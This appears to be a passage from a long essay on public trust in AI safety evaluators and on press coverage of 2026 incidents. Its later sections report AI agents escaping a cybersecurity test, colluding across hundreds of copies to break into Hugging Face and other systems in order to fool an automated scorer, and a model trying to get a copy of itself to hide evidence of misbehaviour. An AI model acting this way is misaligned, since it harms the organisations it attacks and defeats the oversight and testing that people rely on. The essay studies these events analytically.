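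The most direct evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 survey, in which Bryson Gillette asked people whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. The most trusted sources included AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, international bodies and independent technology journalists. University researchers were among the top choices both of people who wanted expert-level AI to go ahead under current conditions and of people who didn't, though the two groups agreed on little else.

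The institute is itself a nonprofit, so a high rank for nonprofit researchers benefits it in a way that the result for universities doesn't. A high rank for university researchers is consistent with the Annenberg study, because they could be the most trusted people in a field that the public trusts less than other sciences.

Knowing more about AI didn't reliably make people more trusting. One in five people trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, compared with 26% of those who scored highest on the test of knowledge about AI's abilities. People with low scores trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted researchers at universities and nonprofits. People who know more about AI seem to distinguish more sharply between researchers and companies, but some of them seem to end up trusting neither.

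University researchers therefore seem to avoid part of this loss of trust. The public probably trusts company researchers less, because it sees a person who tests models at Anthropic or OpenAI as an AI scientist who also works for an industry that few people call sincere about limiting harm. None of these surveys asked about company researchers separately from their employers.

### Wanting a test, knowing the tester, believing the result

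The 72% in Gallup's survey and the 89% in Verasight's measure opinions about what should happen. A respondent could choose independent experts in the first survey and support third-party review in the second without being able to name anyone who does this work, or even knowing whether such evaluators exist.

Pollsters and respondents may also understand "independent" differently. Gallup listed independent experts and the government as separate testers, so METR would fall under the first and the UK's AI Security Institute under the second, although both are independent of the AI companies. Respondents might think of university professors or the laboratories that test car seats. They probably wouldn't think of a nonprofit that depends on grants from a donor with views about AI risk, and they might choose differently if they did.

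Wanting a test doesn't guarantee believing its result either. Verasight found that 89% supported independent review, and Bryson Gillette that about 20% trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. If both figures are right and opinion didn't change much in the nine months between the surveys, the two groups must overlap by at least 9 percentage points:

89% + 20% − 100% = 9%

At least about one in eleven Americans would then want a review without trusting anyone to tell them about AI safety. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a compulsory test can force a company to be careful even if no member of the public reads the report. Prescription medicines work roughly like this in the United States. Drug makers are slightly more distrusted than AI companies in Morning Consult's ranking, but people take their pills, partly because a government agency has reviewed the trials, even though few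 patients could say what the trials found.

Strong public support for testing could therefore lead to laws, funding and more evaluators without increasing public awareness of AI safety research or the credit it receives. Campaigners also can't use the 72% figure to show that the public would believe an evaluator's findings.

Asking people directly whether they trust a particular evaluator raises a different problem, because their answers may depend on how the survey describes it. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, people could move the mouse over the name of a little-known body, such as the Partnership on AI, an association of companies, academics and civil society groups, to read a short description. About one in five still answered "don't know", and the others may have been reacting mostly to the description. A pollster who called METR "a nonprofit that tests AI for dangers" would probably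 get a warmer response than one who called it "a group funded by donors worried about AI", though both descriptions would be fair.

Survey descriptions of organisations can also go out of date. In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe used OpenAI as their example of a nonprofit AI research organisation and described it as seeking to develop safe AI with backing from technology investors. Respondents had slightly less confidence in such organisations than in university researchers. Nine months later, OpenAI announced that it was restructuring as a "capped-profit" company to attract investment.

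## Whether independent checking makes a safety claim more believable

Most Americans want outsiders to test AI. To find out whether the public would believe the outsiders' results, researchers have to show several groups the same result, change only who reports it, and compare how strongly each group believes it.

### Expertise, trustworthiness and self-interest

Psychologists usually divide a source's credibility into expertise (the ability to find out the truth) and trustworthiness (the willingness to report it). A frontier company knows more about its own models than anyone else, since it has the training records, the internal tests and the logs of real conversations. But it could lose customers if a model looks dangerous, which gives it a reason not to report problems. Someone could therefore reasonably think that Anthropic knows more than anyone else about whether Claude is safe, and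 still not trust what Anthropic says about it.

Still, a company's report of failures in its own model deserves more belief than its report of a perfect score, because the company has little reason to invent failures. Warnings that hurt the speaker deserve more belief for the same reason.

Specialists, too, can find reported problems more reassuring than a clean record. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated on tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, because a company that catches and reports such incidents would probably also catch something worse. A much cleaner record from a later model could worry METR more, since that model might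 have learned to avoid detection.

This works only if the audience agrees that the admission hurts the company, and Denise doesn't, because she took it as the company showing off. But almost everyone can see that a company gains from announcing that its model passed a safety test. Outside checking should therefore increase belief in good news more than in bad news, except among people who suspect the bad news is hype.

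How much a check should add also depends on what the checker can see. In the earlier invented example, Denise was 39% sure that a model deceived its testers after the company said so, because she thought the company liked the publicity. Suppose an outside evaluator now confirms the finding. If the evaluator would confirm a true finding 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, she should be 85% sure:

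(0.39 × 0.90) / (0.39 × 0.90 + 0.61 × 0.10) ≈ 0.85

If the evaluator sees only evidence the company picked, and so would confirm a false finding half the time, the 0.10 becomes 0.50 and her confidence reaches only 54%. The evaluator could be honest in both cases.

### Experiments that changed the messenger

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested whether the source matters for a different kind of claim about AI, one about its energy use. They recruited 2,142 Americans through the paid-survey website Prolific. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read one of four versions of a paragraph. Two versions were positive, saying that AI could cut the energy use of buildings, and two were negative, saying that AI could use as much electricity as a whole country. In each pair, one version credited a scientific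 source and the other credited a news article.

Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100. The table shows how far each paragraph moved the average from the control group's 8.5.

| Paragraph | Scientific source | News article |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Switching from a negative to a positive paragraph changed the ratings by about 50 points, and switching the messenger changed them by 2 at most. Of the many other outcomes in the study, which included support for regulation and plans to use chatbots, the messenger made a clear difference to only one, the appeal of an AI-enabled fridge. One such result could easily come from chance when researchers make that many comparisons. (A sentence in the discussion says that the messenger "generally did impact" the effects, but it contradicts the results and the abstract and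 is probably a typing error.)

Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on how households choose their heating. It compared four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness, and again the content of the message mattered while the messenger did not.

Neither experiment transfers well to AI safety. The versions of the Canadian team's paragraphs differed by only a few words, such as "a recent scientific study" in place of "a recent news article", which a hurried reader could miss. The news articles were also reporting scientists' work, so participants had little reason to believe one version more than the other. Most importantly, neither source had anything to sell, so the study can't show what would happen if one paragraph came from OpenAI and the other from an evaluator.

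It does suggest that adding "scientists found" to a story won't make it much more convincing. It may also mean that people without firm views mostly accept what they read in a clear paragraph. If they treat safety findings the same way, a company's report might convince them about as well as anyone else's, at least until a critic calls it marketing.

### Telling people about the safeguards

Evaluators often try to earn trust by publishing rules against conflicts of interest. An experiment on climate science gives some reason to doubt that such rules persuade many people. *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,545 Americans and measured two qualities of climate scientists that closely match expertise and trustworthiness. The first was skill, the ability to detect the truth about climate change, and the second was bias, the tendency to express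 a position regardless of the evidence.

Some participants first read about the long history and foundations of climate science, others read about the institutional limits on bias in the field, and a control group read neither. On scales from 0 to 100, the history text raised belief in human-caused climate change by about 2.4 points and the perceived skill of the scientists who accept it by about 2.1 points. The text about institutions raised perceived skill by about 1.9 points but had little effect on perceived bias, even though it described the limits on bias. The researchers estimated a 73% probability that the text about institutions raised belief in climate change at all, compared with 99% for the history text.

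If the same is true of AI, a newspaper would raise METR's credibility more by explaining how it measures a model than by describing its conflict-of-interest policy. Both effects were small, but Americans have been arguing about climate scientists for decades. Most people have probably never formed an opinion of an AI evaluator, so a paragraph about one might change their views more.

The experiment also found that agreement among experts can arouse suspicion. Participants considered hypothetical surveys in which between 50% and 99% of climate scientists agreed. As agreement rose, they thought the scientists in the majority were more skilled but also more biased. When agreement rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of participants became less convinced of human-caused climate change. Orchinik and colleagues point out that experts may agree almost unanimously because they are skilled or because they are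 colluding.

An evaluator that always agreed with a company could face the same suspicion as the company. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. That disagreement makes METR's agreement on the main point more valuable, because it shows that METR was willing to contradict the company in public.

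### What an audit should add

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for outside checking. It argues that companies can't earn trust just by publishing more, because many details have to stay confidential and take an expert to interpret. It also argues that outsiders are right to doubt companies that check "their own homework", given the record of self-checking in other industries. It proposes auditors who would see non-public information, verify the companies' claims and publish conclusions, much as financial auditors do.

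The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the top level, they could rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the result. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best current practice at the first level and said the top two were not yet feasible. By their account, even a good outside evaluation at the time relied partly on what the company said.

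The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work and would gain from more of it. A strict reader would discount the argument slightly for that reason, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The paper itself recommends disclosing financial relationships. It also recommends standard contracts, so that companies can't seek out a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and companies.

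Independent checking is meant to create "justified confidence", meaning that people would have good reasons to believe an audited claim. But even a perfect audit would produce very little confidence if nobody had heard of it.

### How independent the evaluators are

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* describes the organization's funding in unusual detail. In 2025, 32% of Transluce's revenue came from employees of Anthropic and 6% from employees of OpenAI, all as donations without conditions. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations. The policy also bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a company from evaluating that company's systems.

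Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, whose staff gave 6% of Transluce's funding. A bigger concern than Transluce going easy on OpenAI is that it will try to please donors at a rival company. There is no evidence that it has done either.

METR is also funded by donations, and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it free access to their models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

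Social ties between testers and developers are hard to avoid in a small field, where the people who can test a frontier model have often worked with the people who build one. The testers' lack of authority is a stronger objection. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but METR is there by invitation and lacks the examiners' legal authority.

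Goodfire, an interpretability company that will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, has the weakest claim to independence in this work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work because Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

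### The terms of access

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. A Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes the terms on publication. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these agreements.

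| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Office space, company laptops and internal tools, about the same as Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data, test results and researchers | A handful of models, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
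| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model designs | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | None that amounts to a veto | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

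All three groups can tell readers how the redactions affected their work. OpenAI can also ask for delays in publication. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who come in and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. But it doesn't pay them, and an oversight committee of its foundation's board will receive their complete findings.

Transluce warns that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise calls the pilot much more restrictive than Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he is glad that OpenAI is doing it at all, voluntarily and with credible partners.

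Anthropic's written terms look better, but their first big test was discouraging. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, much more than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster.

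The chair of a British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who runs the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied in a letter on 4 December that the committee could not have the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

The redactions may be justified, because a company that worries about a race to build more powerful AI shouldn't publish instructions for building it faster. But the public can't check the evidence, so it has to trust METR's judgement of it. Still, Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent METR's conclusion. According to White, METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

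Independent reports can be published without such heavy redactions. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

METR is open about the limits of its work. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said that the review had not changed its conclusions, but that nobody should treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It also said that its main measurement was unreliable. Its estimate of the length of task that the model could complete half the time ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the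 model's cheating. Few organisations admit that their main number is unreliable, and METR's willingness to do so is a reason to trust it more.

An informed reader should give a lot of weight to a bad finding that an embedded evaluator publishes, because it has survived a review by a company with reasons to dislike it. A clean report deserves less weight, because it may mean either that the model is safe or that the evaluators couldn't see the problem or couldn't publish it. For example, Transluce's agreement forbids it to publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, so readers learn nothing about those models if it reports nothing alarming about them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access, resources or influence over the company's decisions.

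But few people will read the terms. Those who see only a headline about outsiders working inside OpenAI may trust the eventual reports too much, while others may dismiss them altogether if they hear that the company can edit the reports.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could start with two real findings about a well-known model, one alarming and one reassuring, that several kinds of organisation have each reported. Every version of the text would then be true, and nobody would have to deceive the participants. Each participant would read one short article about one finding, with the source in the headline and again in the text so that it is hard to miss. The articles would be identical except for the source, which would be one of these:

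- the company that made the model
- the same company, with a sentence saying that an independent group had checked the result
- a nonprofit evaluator
- a university team
- a government institute

Participants would then say how likely the finding was to be true, from 0 to 100, and rate the source's expertise and bias separately. People sometimes say they believe things they wouldn't act on, so the researchers would also give each participant a dollar to bet on whether another team had found the same thing when it repeated the test. A week later, the researchers would ask participants what the finding was and who had produced it. The answers would measure belief and attribution, the two parts of credit.

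Five sources and two findings make ten groups. The most demanding comparison is whether an independent check adds more belief to the reassuring finding than to the alarming one. Suppose that answers typically vary by 28 points around the average and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the two effects. Each group would need this many people:

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 28² / 5² ≈ 983

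The whole experiment would need about 10,000 participants, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their studies of extinction headlines. Four more groups could read the evaluator's article with an added disclosure that either employees of AI companies donate to the evaluator or the company had redacted most of the evidence.

If people believed the company as much as the other sources about the bad result but less about the good one, they would be sensibly allowing for self-interest. If they believed it less about both, outside groups would have a strong reason to publish under their own names. If they believed all five sources equally, suspicion of companies couldn't explain much of the public's failure to give safety research credit. The worst result for evaluators would be if the disclosures cancelled out all the credibility gained from independence, because the evaluators who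 were most honest about their terms would then be no more believable than the companies they check.

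## How the 2026 rogue-agent reports were covered

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that companies were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. On 26 August OpenAI and a team of outside researchers published separate reports on one of these break-ins. Two weeks later a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. The coverage therefore allows comparisons between a company's report and an independent one, and between a research finding and a personal warning.

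Each explanation for why safety research is little known predicts something about this coverage. If newsrooms follow the companies, reporters should have favoured OpenAI's report and either ignored the outsiders' findings or credited them to OpenAI. If people take safety warnings for marketing, they should have doubted the companies' disclosures and been more willing to believe outsiders. If the research is hard to convey, articles should have described the break-in but left out or garbled what the researchers learned about it.

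### From July to October

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was affected. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that the agents were its own and said so publicly on 21 July. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test and had escaped the environment meant to contain them.

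The first news stories relied on OpenAI's announcement. Reuters' *OpenAI models 'go rogue'* (2026) and Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) both described a single agent.

On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had also got into real organisations' systems during tests. By mid-September, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, counted four victims of Anthropic's agents and one of Meta's. The same month the Indian Express reported similar intrusions by Google's model, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

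The companies didn't disclose everything voluntarily. Reuters was the first to report that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German wiki. Outside researchers uncovered an attack on RubyGems, a software repository, before OpenAI confirmed on 11 September that its agents were involved.

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three of its safety researchers.

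### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI's report of 26 August was 37 pages long, and the report by three outside researchers was 91. The researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI invited them, chose the dates they could examine and kept the right to redact non-public information.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) put the number of agents far higher than the early stories had. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's own report gave no number, but the company accepted METR's, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

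METR and Redwood, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, also told Forlini that the agents could already produce answers to their test. They said the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate. Journalists had commonly reported that the agents attacked to cheat on the test, which many readers would take to mean stealing the answers.

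An AI system that works on deceiving its graders is a central concern of safety research, for much the same reason that a teacher should worry about a student who already has the exam answers but breaks into the office to find out how the teacher catches cheats. That break-in should worry the teacher more than one to steal the answer key for a single exam, because every later exam depends on the same methods.

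The findings are limited because the investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their remit also did not include checking OpenAI's own report.

### Eight news reports compared

Four of the reports in the table below concern the break-in and appeared on 26 or 27 August: Forlini's article in Fortune, the Washington Examiner's article, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and a Reuters story that Insurance Journal ran as *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026).

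The other four appeared on 9 or 10 September and concern Coxon. The PBS website carried an Associated Press story, Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Axios published two, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) and *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Fortune published Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

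A "finding" here means a result of testing or investigating AI systems, so an estimate of the chance of extinction doesn't count.

| Report | In the headline | Quoted | Finding explained | Who gets credit for the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, 26 August | OpenAI | OpenAI's report | Yes: training may have reinforced some of the behaviour | OpenAI |
| Forlini, 26 August | OpenAI and "independent firms" | OpenAI, METR and Redwood | Yes: why the agents attacked | METR and Redwood, but no individuals |
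| Insurance Journal (Reuters), 27 August | OpenAI | OpenAI's report and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research | Yes: agents also cheated on tests that had nothing to do with hacking | OpenAI |
| Washington Examiner, 27 August | OpenAI's agents | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Partly: the number of agents, with a vague motive | METR, but not Redwood or any individual |
| Huamani, 9 September | An Anthropic researcher | Coxon and Anthropic | No | – |
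| Axios on the insiders, 9 September | Anthropic insiders | Coxon, Hubinger and Samuel Marks of Anthropic | No | – |
| Axios on the debate, 9 September | No person or organisation | Coxon, Hubinger, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano | No | – |
| Lichtenberg, 10 September | No person or organisation | Coxon, two earlier leavers, Anthropic staff and Senator Ted Cruz | No | – |

These eight articles are not a random sample, and five of them come from two outlets. They can illustrate a pattern in the coverage but can't be used to measure it, because a different eight might not show the same pattern.

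Six of the headlines mention OpenAI or Anthropic, and none mentions METR or Redwood. The first explanation predicts this pattern, but the support is weak because OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, so any fair headline about it would mention OpenAI. Hugging Face appears in three headlines for the same reason.

All four August articles explained at least part of a finding, but none named anyone who had produced one. The only safety researcher they named was Ladish, who was commenting on OpenAI's work. In September, when there was no finding to explain, reporters named researchers freely. Across all eight articles, they described Hubinger's fears but never mentioned Wijk, Cotra or Greenblatt.

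### Whether METR got the credit

OpenAI's report didn't say how many agents took part, so an article that gave the figure of 700 or 1,200 must have relied on the outside investigation, directly or second-hand. The figures therefore make it possible to check whether reporters credited the investigators when they used their work. Seven articles that gave at least one of the figures credited them as follows:

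- Forlini credited METR and Redwood.
- The Washington Examiner credited METR.
- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, a column for Semafor, credited METR, spelled out its full name and mentioned the contractor from Redwood.
- Shivam (2026), in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, credited OpenAI's report and METR's investigation together.
- Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) gave the investigation to OpenAI in the headline and credited OpenAI, METR and Redwood in the text.
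- Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026), a newsletter item, opened by crediting "investigators".
- Futrelle, in The Nation, credited independent researchers whom OpenAI had brought in, and later named Cotra as one of them.

None of the seven articles credited OpenAI alone in the text, so the prediction that reporters would credit the company with the outsiders' findings was wrong, except in one headline. Redwood has more reason to complain than METR, because Redwood's chief scientist was one of the three authors and reporters often treated the work as METR's alone.

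The prediction that reporters would start from the company's report was more accurate. The Reuters and Axios articles relied on OpenAI's report and left out METR's, which came out the same day. Both newsrooms may have finished their stories before anyone had time to read METR's 91 pages. But it was possible to cover both reports that day, as Forlini's article did at 3 p.m. New York time.

Axios' coverage then changed within a week. It didn't mention METR on 26 August, credited METR and Redwood in the text on 29 August, and named all three investigators on 1 September, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The same day, Fortune (2026) examined how independent the investigation had been, asking why OpenAI had given the investigators only six days and had kept the agents' earlier escape attempts out of their remit.

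This fits the version of the first explanation in which reporters favour whatever takes less work. OpenAI's report was shorter, and reporters already knew to expect news from OpenAI. Once they had time to read METR's, some of them preferred it, as did specialists. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's report had disappointed him and that METR's was much more alarming than he had expected.

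METR also made its findings easier to use by summarising them in a thread on X and giving Fortune a statement explaining the motive. Forlini quoted both. Companies usually provide this kind of information subsidy. It may have helped METR get more credit than a university team with a 91-page paper and no press officer would have, although one case can't show how much.

### Whether the finding survived

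The corrected motive is a good test of whether the research is too hard to convey, because it is easy to get slightly wrong. Forlini explained it correctly in several paragraphs. Albergotti did so in one clause, writing that the attacks were part of "a broader effort to fool the scorer for a cybersecurity benchmark". The Washington Examiner reported that the agents wanted to work out how to get past a common hacking evaluation. That isn't false, but readers who had already heard that the agents were stealing answers would see no reason to change their minds.

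The Washington Examiner also reported that the attack lasted six days. According to the investigators, it began on 11 July and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. The agents had been exchanging messages for about six days, so the writer may have confused the two periods.

These losses are small compared with those in coverage of the 2025 blackmail test, when most headlines left out that it was a test. The third explanation mostly fails here. If a columnist can state the central finding in one clause, reporters who left it out had other reasons.

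But the Hugging Face report was unusually easy to retell because it had a real victim, included thousands of messages in plain English, and described events in order. Most safety research has none of these features. An interpretability paper on which parts of a model become active when it is uncertain would be a much harder test of press coverage, and there was no such test in the summer's news.

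Reporters left out the limits of the research more often than its findings. None of the four August articles in the table mentioned that the investigators had relied on unreliable AI agents for much of their analysis. Forlini and the Washington Examiner qualified the totals only with words such as "about" and "roughly". The totals are probably sound, since OpenAI accepted the figure for the attack, but readers had no way to know that some of the other details were less reliable.

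### A resignation and a report

Coxon's post on X had more than 100 million views within days. By 10 September, Fortune (2026) put the total at over 150 million. Lichtenberg compares the post with two earlier ones about resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days.

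X's view count can include the same person more than once, so it doesn't support Huamani's statement that the posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight". But even at an average of five views per person, the count would represent about 20 million people, and it is unlikely that as many saw a 91-page investigation.

None of these reports gives a view count for METR's thread, and nobody seems to have published a count of articles about the two events. By a rough count, two outlets covered the events more evenly than the views suggest. Axios published at least three articles about the August reports and at least three about Coxon, including Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the shares he gave up. Fortune published at least two about the reports and three about Coxon. The main difference at Axios was that its three articles about the reports came out over a week, while its three about Coxon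 came out on a single day.

Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" was also short enough for a headline. It appeared in Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026), The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. No phrase from METR's report spread in the same way.

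The three headlines call Coxon a researcher or a worker, and few readers would guess what kind. The Next Web reported that he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. So the most widely seen message about AI safety that year came from someone who had helped build the models rather than test them. The Next Web also pointed out that he had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure the companies were under, but had not called it fake. That claim about safety research is less memorable than a claim about everyone dying.

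Lichtenberg thinks this warning spread when similar ones hadn't because it came after the public had turned against AI's data centres. By September, polls by Gallup and by the Economist with YouGov had both found at least 71% of respondents opposed to having one nearby. He also describes Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's theory of the availability cascade, in which a claim seems increasingly plausible just because people keep repeating it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

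The data-centre explanation is plausible but incomplete. By Lichtenberg's own account, opinion turned in February and March, around the time of Sharma's resignation, yet that resignation got about a hundredth as many views as Coxon's. Opposition kept growing afterwards, but the summer's break-ins also happened between the two resignations. When Coxon warned of "superhuman systems that can hack anything", readers had been hearing about hacks by AI systems for two months. A summary of Huo's (2026) NPR report, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, names Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face hack as the events that had caught the public's attention. Hubinger's support also mattered, and Axios judged that it made the warning "vastly more explosive".

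If the break-ins prepared the audience, safety research may have contributed to Coxon's success without getting credit. Huamani's article, for example, mentioned that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken out of their tests, citing announcements by the two companies. A reader like Denise could have learned from it that AI agents escape and that an insider is frightened, but not that anyone outside the companies had investigated.

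The Associated Press reported, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October and accused them of a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

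Readers of that story could learn that OpenAI has safety researchers and that an outside evaluator, METR, works with them, which is more than they could learn from the Associated Press story about Coxon. But METR was mentioned because of an argument about how people should talk to it, not because of its findings.

### Politicians

Politicians reacted to the break-ins before METR published anything. The Washington Examiner reported that members of Congress had expressed alarm in July, that the White House had followed the situation, and that Altman had briefed federal lawmakers. Earlier in the week that the two reports came out, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and attorneys general from other states asked the company to preserve documents.

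The reaction to Coxon was faster and more public. Within about 48 hours, Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, who usually votes with the Democrats, had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was arranging a briefing for other senators. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg found no response as quick or as bipartisan to any earlier warning.

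None of the politicians' reactions in these articles mentions what METR and Redwood found. Their staff may still have read the report, and senators speaking to reporters naturally answer questions about the day's news. But the break-in and the resignation clearly prompted politicians to respond, and the research may have reached them only through news stories about those two events.

### Warning or publicity

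Futrelle compared the summer's disclosures to cockroaches, because seeing one usually means there are more, and concluded that people should be afraid and governments should regulate aggressively. He quoted Cotra's judgement that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra had published this on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, where she said the opinions were her own and not those of her employer or fellow investigators. Futrelle correctly attributed the remark to her, but a reader could still easily mistake it for a finding of the report.

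Other writers saw the reports as publicity. In *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?*, an article in Pakistan's Express Tribune, Hussain (2026) drew on a New York Post investigation which claimed that OpenAI and Anthropic had oversold the incidents to win rules that would keep out competitors. Hussain added that the order of the disclosures suggested "a well-orchestrated PR campaign".

The dates don't support the idea that OpenAI planned the disclosures as a campaign to make its AI look terrifying. Hugging Face, the victim, made the first disclosure, four days before OpenAI says it had evidence that its own agents were responsible. Even if OpenAI knew earlier, a company planning a campaign would be unlikely to let its victim speak first. Reuters and outside researchers, not OpenAI, revealed the German wiki and RubyGems incidents, and OpenAI called its agents' actions at RubyGems "benign", which a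 company trying to make its AI look terrifying would hardly do.

OpenAI's August report was also poorly suited to scaring people. In its technical report, OpenAI described the agents' behaviour as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. Forlini noted that OpenAI had left out the chilling messages between agents that its staff had already shown at a security conference. Meanwhile, the company faced a subpoena and had delayed the release of its next model.

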